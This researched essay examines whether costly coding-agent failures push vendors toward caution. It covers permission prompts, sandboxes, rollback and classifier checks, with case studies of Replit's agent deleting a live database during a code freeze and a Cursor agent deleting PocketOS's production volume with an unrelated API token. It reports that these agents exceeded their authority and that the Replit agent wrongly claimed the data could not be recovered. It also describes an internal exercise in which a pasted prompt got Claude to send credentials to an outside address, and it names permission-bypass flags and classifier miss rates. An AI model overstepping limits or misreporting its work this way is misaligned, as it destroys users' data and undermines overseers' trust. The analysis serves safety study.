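# Whether costly AI agent failures push vendors back toward caution

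## What it means for an AI agent, or its vendor, to be cautious

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands or editing files. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent has often acted before anyone reads what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer no longer worked. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

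Some people expect costly failures to make the AI agent industry more careful. They argue that users punish errors, so a vendor (the company that sells the agent) gains by building one that stops and asks at the right moments. Others argue that buyers cannot see most of what makes an agent safe, so vendors cut it even after costly failures. "Careful" has several meanings, and testing either claim requires specifying which one is meant.

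### Coding agents and the systems they touch

Early coding assistants proposed lines of code, which a programmer read and pasted in. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write the code into the files and run it. Claude Code works on the user's machine and can reach its files, network connection and shell, the text interface for giving a computer commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) argues that coding agents have limited use without such access. It adds that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

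The original safeguard was the permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network.

Users can switch the prompts off with a bypass mode, which in Claude Code can be started with the flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's official documentation, *permission modes*, recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the counterpart in Codex, full access, which removes both the prompts and the limits on files and network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reports that approval rules frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, so users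 switch to full access.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, and the worst thing within reach is often a production database, the live database that a running service and its customers depend on. A wrong command may waste an afternoon if it runs on a copy used for building and testing, but in production it can take the service down and erase orders or accounts that exist nowhere else. The two commands may differ only in the address they go to and the password they use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harmful actions from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. Anthropic has had near misses itself. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempts to run migrations (scripted changes to a database) against a production database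 among past entries in an internal log of agent misbehaviour.

### Five things that go by the name of caution

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Vendors can reduce one or the other in at least five ways.

The most visible form of caution is asking the user for permission. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests and waits for an answer. This protection depends on the user's ability to judge the request. Anthropic considered it workable for Claude Code because the average user is a developer who knows what a delete command does. The company doubted that it would work as well for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, whose users may not be able to read shell commands.

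For Cowork, Anthropic relied on containment, which limits what an agent can reach or damage. The first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's own, and could access little beyond the folder the user had selected. One setting lets the agent read and write files in that folder but not delete them. Containment matters most when nobody notices a problem. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that contained, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

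Reversibility lets the agent act freely but ensures that its actions can be undone, through backups, rollback or delayed deletion. Claude Code snapshots the code before each user instruction, keeps file snapshots for the hundred most recent instructions, and lets the user rewind to any of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding undoes edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. It therefore cannot recover a folder that the agent deleted with a shell command, or restore a remote database, which the snapshots do not include.

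An automatic check is a separate program or model that reviews an action and can block it without asking the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the user's messages and the agent's commands. By default, it blocks many kinds of actions, including production deployments and migrations. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through.

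A vendor can also release a product late, or not at all. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could cause too much damage to ship. Withholding a model prevents every kind of failure among people without access, but they also lose whatever benefits it would have given them.

Vendors can add one kind of caution while removing another. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, an area where the agent may write files but has no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Claude Code's auto mode replaces asking the user with checking the agent's actions, and it also encourages the model to continue without asking clarifying questions. OpenAI's Auto-review sends requests to leave the Codex sandbox to a reviewing agent instead of the user. The sandbox stays in place, but sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual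 approval. Judged by the number of prompts, all three changes look like retreats from caution, but the sandbox clearly limits what the agent could destroy, and the merit of the other two depends on how good the checker is. Whether vendors have moved "back toward caution" therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of caution.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Asking about everything is not obviously more sensible than asking about nothing. Calibrated asking means interrupting the user only when the expected loss this prevents outweighs the disruption. The idea predates today's agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1999 paper by Horvitz that advocated using decision theory to choose when software should act and when it should engage the user.

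A simple version needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted, *L* the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, *h* the chance that the user catches it when asked, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Without a prompt the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, only the cases that the user misses do damage, but the interruption costs something every time. Asking is the better choice when

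*p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* + *c* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

An agent might be considering an action that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unwanted and would lose $100,000 if it were. The expected loss is $10. Asking the user first costs $1 of their time. If the user would catch every bad action (*h* = 1), asking prevents the whole expected loss and is worthwhile. If the user would catch only one in twenty (*h* = 0.05), asking prevents 50 cents of it, which is less than the cost of asking. Asking breaks even at *h* = 0.1.

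The dollar figures are invented, but *h* = 0.05 is plausible. Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the prompts that paid testers saw during coding sessions. The testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. With the numbers above, a prompt would be worth $1.70 early in a session and 50 cents later. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so people with their own data at stake may well block more at both points, but that wouldn't obviously explain why the rate fell.

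This fall is called approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Each prompt lowers *h* for every prompt that follows, a cost that *c* leaves out. Suppose an agent takes a hundred actions. Ninety-nine are harmless, and one, near the end, has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying something worth $100,000. If the agent asks only about that one, and the user catches 17% of bad actions, the prompt prevents $170 of expected loss for $1. If the agent asks about all hundred, the user catches only 5% by the time the dangerous one appears, so the prompts together prevent $50 of expected loss for $100. The ninety-nine needless prompts add $99 in attention costs and reduce the expected loss prevented by $120. An essay on AI as normal technology from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that when humans must approve every action,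 they tend to end up approving without review, or else the product loses out to a less safe one that skips approval.

The formula also shows why fewer prompts can be reasonable. Backups might cut the $100,000 loss to $5,000 of restoration work. The expected loss is then 50 cents, so a $1 prompt is not worth showing even to a user who catches every unwanted action. An automatic check lowers *p* instead. If it stops 83% of unwanted actions, the original $10 expected loss falls to $1.70, and prompting a tired user with *h* = 0.05 would save less than 9 cents of that. A vendor that contains its agent and then asks less may therefore be responding to a lower expected loss, while one that asks less and changes nothing else has to argue that its users were not reading the prompts anyway.

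The formula assumes that somebody knows *p* and *L*. Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which an agent treats a shared resource as a test one. An agent making such a mistake has misjudged *L*, so if it decides for itself when to ask, it won't ask when asking matters most. This is a decent argument for some crude fixed rules, such as always stopping before a change to production, even though they produce prompts that the formula wouldn't justify.

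Interruptions can also save the user time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) presents a model that places confirmation points within a long task to minimise the user's total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their errors, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Because the baseline had only that one confirmation, the result is stronger evidence against asking too late than for asking often.

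Wang and colleagues study one person overseeing several agents at once, each of which is missing some piece of information. An agent can search for the answer itself, ask, or work on other parts of the task, and all the agents' questions compete for the same person's attention. They prove that no rule that treats each agent in isolation is optimal. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. In simulated cases, their coordinated policy cut total cost by 18% to 31% on average against three standard rules, which suggests that vendors could get more value from the same amount of human attention. But the model assumes that the human always answers correctly. It counts interruptions and waiting but leaves out fatigue, which is what lowers *h*.

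### Telling whether a failure caused a change

When a vendor adds a safeguard after a public failure, the order of events is weak evidence that the failure caused the change, since agent products change all the time. The evidence is stronger when the safeguard comes soon after the failure and closely fits it. For example, between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported to Anthropic that a settings file in a downloaded project could make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic then stopped Claude Code from reading such files until the user agrees, almost certainly because of the reports. The cause is less clear for the sandbox, which Anthropic announced in October 2025, about three months after the Replit deletion. Someone looking only at the dates could take it for a reaction to another company's failure.

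A vendor's stated reasons for adding a safeguard are useful but weak evidence of what prompted it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives three reasons for the sandbox: constant approvals slow work down, they cause approval fatigue, and hidden instructions in a file or web page can hijack the agent, which is called prompt injection. It names no incident. But a company may present a forced repair as a long-held plan, or a feature that took months to build as a swift response to customers.

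So it matters whether the vendor had already planned the change, which outsiders usually can't tell. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and lack both the agent's activity logs and the developer's change logs. Their example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders couldn't establish from public information exactly why the agent had complied or whether the fix was adequate. Ezell and colleagues study the causes of incidents, not of vendors' decisions, but dating a decision would take much the same records. Without them, the best evidence that a change was already planned is often a public beta or a dated preview from before the failure.

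A change should also last. Vendors weaken safeguards for ordinary commercial reasons, some of them good. Anthropic moved Cowork's main program out of the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside, because any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It considers the loss of security minimal. Claude Code's bypass mode still shows a prompt before commands that it recognises as deleting, for example, the user's whole home directory. A later version added a setting, with "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" in its name, that turns off that prompt too.

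Rivals that had no failure are the nearest thing to a control group. If they make the same change at about the same time as the vendor whose agent failed, a shared cause becomes more likely. Anthropic announced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review the following month. Both companies complained that people approve prompts without understanding them, a problem neither needed a disaster to notice. The comparison can mislead, though, because companies also learn from each other's disasters, and one failure that frightened the whole industry would also make every vendor change at once. The design of the safeguard may then show whether vendors were reacting to a failure or to a shared problem, since a company reacting to a deleted database should have added protection for databases.

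A failure can lead a vendor to change its product without any pressure from customers. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples from internal testing, and those failures cost it no sales.

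## Replit's deleted database and what the company changed

Replit's failure happened in public, unlike those Anthropic found in its own tests. The company runs a website where people with little or no programming experience build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. The agent writes the program, sets up its database and helps put the result online. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried the agent and posted about it on X as he went.

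SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin loved Replit at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had a prototype within hours and didn't mind running up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and about 1,196 on companies.

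A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a program. Lemkin had declared one by typing instructions into the chat, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced it. After the deletion, the agent told him that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he found that rollback did work, and he recovered the records. The next day he complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again within seconds.

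Much of this account rests on Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages. The agent attributed the deletion to panic at seeing empty query results, but a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* adds that Lemkin never published his exact prompts, and questions whether a project a few days old should be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that Fortune quotes that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

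Masad replied on 20 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He promised separate databases for development and production, pointed to a one-click restore, and said Replit was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not touch the code. He also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which Replit would fix. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so Replit was the vendor but not the model provider, and none of these promises involved changing the model itself.

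Lemkin was also to get a refund, which would compensate him but not make another deletion less likely. According to his posts, his extra charges had reached roughly $800 by 17 July, so even a full refund would have cost Replit very little.

### Why a separate database would have saved the records

Until that month, a Replit app had one database, which the live app, the developer's tests and the agent all wrote to. Lemkin hadn't realised this. Replit acknowledged this setup, and that it made updates hard to test safely, in the opening lines of its announcement, which the aggregator PulseAugur reproduces.

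Replit now gives a published app a second database for its live data. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can change the development database but cannot modify the production one. Going by the agent's account, the deletion went roughly like this:

1. The agent queried the database and got nothing back.
2. It wrongly treated this as a reason to act, and issued a destructive command in spite of the freeze.
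3. The command went to the database whose address the agent's session held, in a setting called DATABASE_URL.
4. That address led to the only database the app had, so the live records disappeared.

With separate databases, the first three steps could happen as before, but DATABASE_URL in the agent's session now holds the address of the development database, and only the published app gets the address of the live one. The command would have wiped only test data. The agent can still look at live records through a read-only copy. In the formula for when to ask, *p*, the chance of an unwanted action, stays the same, but *L*, the loss it causes, falls sharply. This is a form of containment that doesn't require the agent's judgment to improve.

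Separating the development and production databases does not protect real data in an unpublished app, because Replit creates the production database only when the user publishes the app. Until then, the agent can still reach that data. The Stack questioned the word "production", which amounts to suggesting that Lemkin's app was still unpublished. If it was, separation alone would not have saved his records. Separation also does not protect an app that keeps its data with another company and stores the password in Replit.

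Publishing also copies changes in structure, such as a new column or a missing table, from the development database to production, but it doesn't copy the data. If the agent deletes every row of a test table, the live rows survive the next update, but if it removes the table itself, publishing the update would remove the live table too. Replit guards against this by comparing the two structures, flagging changes that could destroy data, and letting the user try the app on a temporary copy of production before approving. The user still has to answer a permission prompt before the agent's changes reach the live database, though only once per release instead of once per command, which should reduce approval fatigue. However, many of these users are not programmers, and Replit wrote in December 2025 that a user may not know what a database migration is.

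### The rollback that already worked

Replit had offered rollback, a form of reversibility, well before Lemkin's project. Kahkesh's release notes for Replit, *December 6, 2024*, announced that users could restore a database to any point in the past seven days. In May 2025 Replit added App History, which restores an app's code and database together. Soto (2025) explains the mechanism in *Replit App History*, written on behalf of Neon, which hosted Replit's databases. Neon records every change to the data. When a user opens an old checkpoint, Neon creates a branch of the database as it stood at that checkpoint, without copying all of it, and Replit loads the code and the agent's memory from the same time. If the user decides to keep the old version, the branch replaces the current database.

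That already covers nearly everything SaaStr later described as a strengthened checkpoint system. The Stack found the feature in Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that a rollback also reverts database changes. The agent lacked this information and told Lemkin the opposite. A customer who believed it might have given up while the data was still recoverable. Replit fixed this by letting the agent consult the documentation, a change it announced in its August 1, 2025 release notes, twelve days after Masad had identified the problem.

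Users can still undo changes in the 2026 product, but they now restore development and production data separately. According to Replit's guide to restoring data, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code and the development database and never changes production. To restore live data, the owner uses a separate tool, which can go back to any second in the last seven days by default, or in the last 28 on the more expensive plans. Users can also schedule daily backups. But a restore replaces the live data with an earlier version, so if a shop loses its customer table at noon and restores it at five, it loses the afternoon's orders. An owner can also shorten the restore window to six hours or turn it off.

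### A fix that was already in testing

Masad wrote that Replit had worked through the weekend to begin separating the databases. Lemkin's post probably affected the timing, but it can't have been the origin of the idea.

Customers had been asking for separate databases since at least January 2025. In the Replit forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a new user wanted to improve a live app without overwriting its data. The user then noticed that anyone who signed up during testing appeared in the live records, and worked out that there was only one database. Another member replied that Replit did not directly allow two. In *Multiple Databases?*, a user reported that Replit's support staff had suggested building a second app for production and moving the code across by hand.

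The clearest evidence that Replit was testing separate development and production databases before Lemkin reported the deletion comes from *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a thread by the maker of an online basketball game. According to the last reply, Vic Kim of Replit is testing the split, and the reply links to an X post for anyone who wants to join the beta. The number in the post's address encodes when it was posted, which works out to 2 July 2025, sixteen days before Lemkin's report. According to replies in other threads, the beta had about another week to run.

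Replit announced the feature on 21 July, three days after the deletion, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs. Three days is too short to build it, so it was presumably nearly finished already. The deletion may have brought the release forward by days or weeks, and it gave Replit a reason to publicise the feature. A second post, on 29 July, presented separation, rollback and the coming planning mode as ways to prevent another case like Lemkin's.

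Replit also knew about the danger long before the deletion. In December 2025 it wrote that it had discovered early in the agent's development that direct database access was risky, because the agent might irreversibly alter or drop the database. The agent went on sale in September 2024, so for about ten months Replit sold it with that access and relied on snapshots to repair any damage. Knowing the risk led Replit to make the agent's changes reversible fairly quickly, but it restricted the agent's access only after months of requests from customers.

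The agent's access to documentation is the change that the incident most likely caused. It addresses the false statement the agent made to Lemkin, and it came within two weeks.

Replit first separated development and production databases only for new apps, with existing apps to follow automatically. This left out the apps most likely to hold real customers' data. The owner of one wrote in *Development Database?* that the label "Development Database" had appeared overnight above the records of live users, and that no production database was visible. A reply explained that Replit had changed the display first and was still working on the migration. Nearly a year later, some older apps still lacked automatic protection. Replit's *Create production database when publishing* tells owners of apps on the older database system to create the second database themselves.

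### Data losses after the change

Replit users have reported lost data since then, though their posts rarely contain enough detail to identify the cause. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, written after separate development and production databases had become available, a user reports that the agent deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. One person replied that the agent shouldn't be able to touch a production database any more, and suspected that the live app was running on the development one. Another blamed vague prompting. The thread doesn't establish whether the first reply is right. If it is, Lemkin's accident was repeated in an app that wasn't using the protection. If it isn't, the protection itself failed, which would be much worse for Replit.

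A second case has a clearer cause. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a Replit user describes copying a live app, which Replit calls remixing, to test large changes safely. The user found that the copy shared the original's database, so the experiments had been altering live data. Earlier, when the same user tried to set up two databases with outside help, the agent had deleted the data, though it was recoverable. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the agent deleted Lemkin's database.

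Some customers would rather not have the protection. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepts the reasons for separating the databases but finds it annoying in an app that changes every day, and asks how to go back. The suggested answer is to give the live app the address of the development database, which restores the arrangement that led to the loss of Lemkin's records.

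Posts like these can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy data, since people whose databases survive have no reason to post. None clearly describes an agent changing a production database that was properly separated from development. The reported losses are consistent with this separation working where it is in place but taking a long time to reach everyone.

### Planning mode and longer unattended runs

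The planning mode that Masad promised appeared in Replit's release notes of 5 September 2025 as Plan mode. In this mode, a user could discuss the project with the agent and get a list of tasks without the agent changing any code or data. Clicking "Start building" approved the list and switched the agent to Build mode, where it carried out the tasks. The agent is therefore contained during the discussion and asks for permission once, at the end. After the user approves the plan, the agent doesn't have to stop before a dangerous step within it.

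The mode would have only partly solved Lemkin's problem. He could have kept talking to the agent during his freeze without putting anything at risk, but SaaStr doubted that the mode amounted to a real code freeze, since nothing stops the agent once someone starts a build. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, notes that Anthropic had already added a plan mode to Claude Code in June, before the deletion. A famous customer's complaint and the general direction of the industry both gave Replit reason to add the mode, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

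Five days after Plan mode, Replit released Agent 3. In a launch post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *ICYMI Replit launches Agent 3 for autonomous workflows and testing*, Masad described it as ten times more autonomous and compared it to a self-driving car. According to Replit's release notes, it could work alone for up to 200 minutes while the user watched its progress on a live monitor. It also tested the apps it built in a real browser and fixed the faults it found. These automatic tests check whether the app works, not whether a command is about to destroy something.

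A week later Replit let users choose how independent the agent should be. Replit's release notes *September 19, 2025* list four levels:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Low | Carries out a list of tasks |
| Medium | Also reviews its code |
| High | Reviews the whole app |
| Max | Plans entirely on its own |

The levels give cautious users some control over how much the agent does. But as Replit describes them, none requires the agent to ask permission before taking a risky action.

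Before the deletion, on 14 July, Replit had promoted web search as a step towards a more autonomous agent. On 22 July, four days after Lemkin's post, it introduced a queue that let users line up further requests so the agent could keep working. The deletion doesn't seem to have slowed the company's move towards autonomy.

Longer runs are defensible for an app with separate databases. The worst the agent can normally do in 200 minutes is ruin a development copy, which the user can roll back, so stopping it every few minutes would waste more time than it saved. An older app with one shared database had no such protection, so a longer run gave the agent more time with access to live data. Replit gave the agent more independence before it had finished protecting every customer's live data from it.

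By late 2026, planning had changed again. Replit's *Plan vs Build mode* describes it as something the agent can do "without a separate mode", often on its own initiative, and advises users who want only a plan to say so explicitly. The agent may well propose plans more often as a result, which is a way of asking before it acts. But users who want it to hold off from changing anything must again type that into the chat, as Lemkin did. Live data is now protected because the agent cannot write to the database that holds it.

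## What other companies changed after their agents destroyed data

Replit sold the agent, hosted its customers' apps and controlled their databases, so it could repair the product on its own. But many agents work across several companies' products. In April 2026, one deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small firm. The agent was built into a code editor made by Cursor and used a model from Anthropic. Railway, a company that hosts other people's software, hosted the database. Railway changed its product within four days. Cursor and Anthropic made no known public comment.

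### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account comes from its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X that drew more than 6.8 million views within five days. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the service. According to Crane, it then went through these steps:

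1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
2. It went looking for an API token, a password that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
3. The token also carried the authority to delete things. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with the volume's identification number.
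4. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers of the rental firms arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

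When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive git commands that the user hasn't requested. As with Replit's agent, the explanation may be no more than plausible text. The rule covers only git, a tool for tracking versions of code that has nothing to do with Railway's disks, though a careful reader would have applied it anyway. Crane concluded that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

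Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to run commands without approval. If it was, there was no permission prompt to stop the command. Otherwise, either Cursor failed to show a prompt or somebody approved the command, and the incident would be better evidence of how useful prompts are.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane posted about it on the 25th, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and described 23 April as the day before it. Two reports date the deletion to 25 April, probably because that was the date of Crane's post. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and ABC News puts the incident on the day before Sunday 26 April.

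### Railway extends its undo window to programs

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. If a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before destroying it, and the owner could cancel the deletion during that time. An earlier engineering post by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab shows that the software marked the volume, calculated a deadline and left the data alone until then. Delete commands sent through the API, the interface that programs use, skipped the delay.

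Railway had documented the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer whose volume had been deleted on 13 April asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletion through the website. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent had sent the command.

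Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, reacted differently when Crane complained publicly eleven days after that deletion. According to Crane, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or automated tests, for it. But Railway's API had worked as documented. Railway does test its own agent, which stages destructive changes for the user to review, but those tests couldn't protect the API from commands sent by other agents.

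More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. On Sunday 26 April he announced that it had. Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). That doesn't include the wait before they connected, and Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. The data survived because Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Such copies may also have existed for the customer who lost a volume on 13 April.

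Railway published its explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Tuesday 28 April. It defended the API for having "honored" the request, which carried a valid token, as it would have for any script. But Railway had by then changed the API so that deletions sent through it also wait 48 hours and the customer can undo them. It also delayed the deletion of backups, which had appeared unavailable after the agent's command. Cooper was less conciliatory the next day, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API.

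The evidence that the incident caused this change is stronger than for Replit's separate databases. In mid-April Railway was treating permanent deletion through the API as documented behaviour, and by the end of the month it had removed that behaviour. The change fixed the exact failure, and it was small enough to build in a few days because the website already delayed deletions. Cooper said that the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had been in development beforehand, but he listed the delayed deletion separately, as something Railway had "since patched".

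Crane had instead asked for destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message or an email to the owner. The host, rather than the agent's vendor, would issue that permission prompt. Railway chose to make such commands reversible, and its account of the API suggests why. Many of the programs that send commands to the API are automated scripts for testing and releasing software, which run with nobody present to confirm anything. A delay lets those scripts keep working, protects against mistakes by people as well as agents, and takes none of the user's attention.

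Even with the delay, a service that loses its volume may go down until somebody notices and restores it, and an owner who is away for a long weekend could miss the deadline. The delay also wouldn't stop an agent that has the database's password from emptying the tables, because that doesn't require deleting the volume.

Railway did less about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or a single environment such as staging, but conceded that the page for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. Railway promised to review that page. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database, but PocketOS needed the token to manage its services' web addresses. If those services were live, the token would have had to work in production, and only one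 limited to changing addresses would have been safe. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway customer asked what the company had changed, and another hoped it would look at token permissions. Railway answered with the two-day grace period.

Cooper also used the occasion to promote a product called Guardrails. On Monday 27 April he posted that Railway had been working on it and that it would be "very topical". Guardrails lets a company's administrators forbid certain actions to other team members. When Railway described it the next day, it offered two restrictions, both on how a service connects to the public internet, so neither would have stopped the agent from deleting a volume.

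Four months later, Railway was still delaying deletions, even though the delay inconveniences customers who do mean to delete something. In August 2026 a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that every way of deleting an unwanted volume reported success but left the volume in place. The customer asked Railway to delete it by hand and to be careful not to touch the live database beside it. Railway's support bot explained that volumes holding data stay for 48 hours and that nobody, including staff, could shorten the wait.

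### Cursor asks less, and Anthropic keeps quiet

Soon after the recovery, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had addressed its part in the deletion. ABC News asked both for comment, but its article credited Cursor with the new safeguards, which were Railway's, so some readers will have concluded that the agent's vendor had fixed the problem.

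Cursor did change how its agent gets approval about five weeks later. On 29 May, a date given by the news site VibeCodeHQ, it released Auto-review, an automatic check with the same name as OpenAI's. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, each command that the agent wants to run, and each request it wants to send to another service, goes through up to three stages:

1. If the user has put the action on a list of allowed ones, it runs immediately.
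2. If the action can run in a sandbox, it runs there.
3. Anything else goes to a second model, the classifier, which can allow the action, tell the agent to try another way, or ask the user.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor built the classifier. A command that runs a script shows little about what the script does, so the classifier can read the script itself. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions. Real sessions contain few disasters, so the company also invented cases in which an agent reads passwords, touches production data or follows instructions from an untrusted source. When the same case sometimes passed and sometimes failed, Cursor concluded that its rules were unclear and rewrote them.

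The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent often finds another way without interrupting the user. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak compare this with some business customers who previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but the 7% is a share of chats and the 40% is a share of actions, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also give no figure for the dangerous actions the classifier misses, which a customer in Crane's position would most want to know. Anthropic published that figure for its own classifier (17% in one small test).

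Auto-review might well have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. The agent's command went to an outside service, so a sandbox that restricts the network would probably have sent it on to the classifier. The classifier checks whether the user's request justifies the action, and Crane had never asked for anything to be deleted. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that the volume was in production. Cursor doesn't promise protection either. By 23 June, its documentation listed Auto-review as the default mode and described the whole arrangement as "best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries", according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which records changes to the documentation.

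Gomes and McPeak give approval fatigue as a reason for the change and don't mention PocketOS. Anthropic and OpenAI had already introduced similar checks that spring, so Cursor was following a trend. It had presumably begun work before Crane's post. The PocketOS incident may have influenced which made-up disasters Cursor included in its tests, but nothing published shows that it did.

Some users wanted to keep approving commands themselves. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, they complained that Cursor kept switching them to Auto-review. The approval prompt had a pre-ticked box that turned on the new mode. One user relied on the old mode for "tight control over terminal commands". A reply on Cursor's behalf explained how to switch back, said the company was looking at the prompt's behaviour, and advised keeping backups of any database the agent could reach.

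Anthropic had recognised this behaviour before the PocketOS incident. It wrote in its engineering post about auto mode that it had documented overeager actions in the system card, or published test report, for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Crane was using. Auto mode runs in Claude Code, so it did not help people who used the same model through Cursor. No change at Anthropic can be traced to the PocketOS incident.

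### Amazon and Alexey Grigorev put people back in charge

Asking did increase in two other cases, both of which involved somebody running an agent on their own systems.

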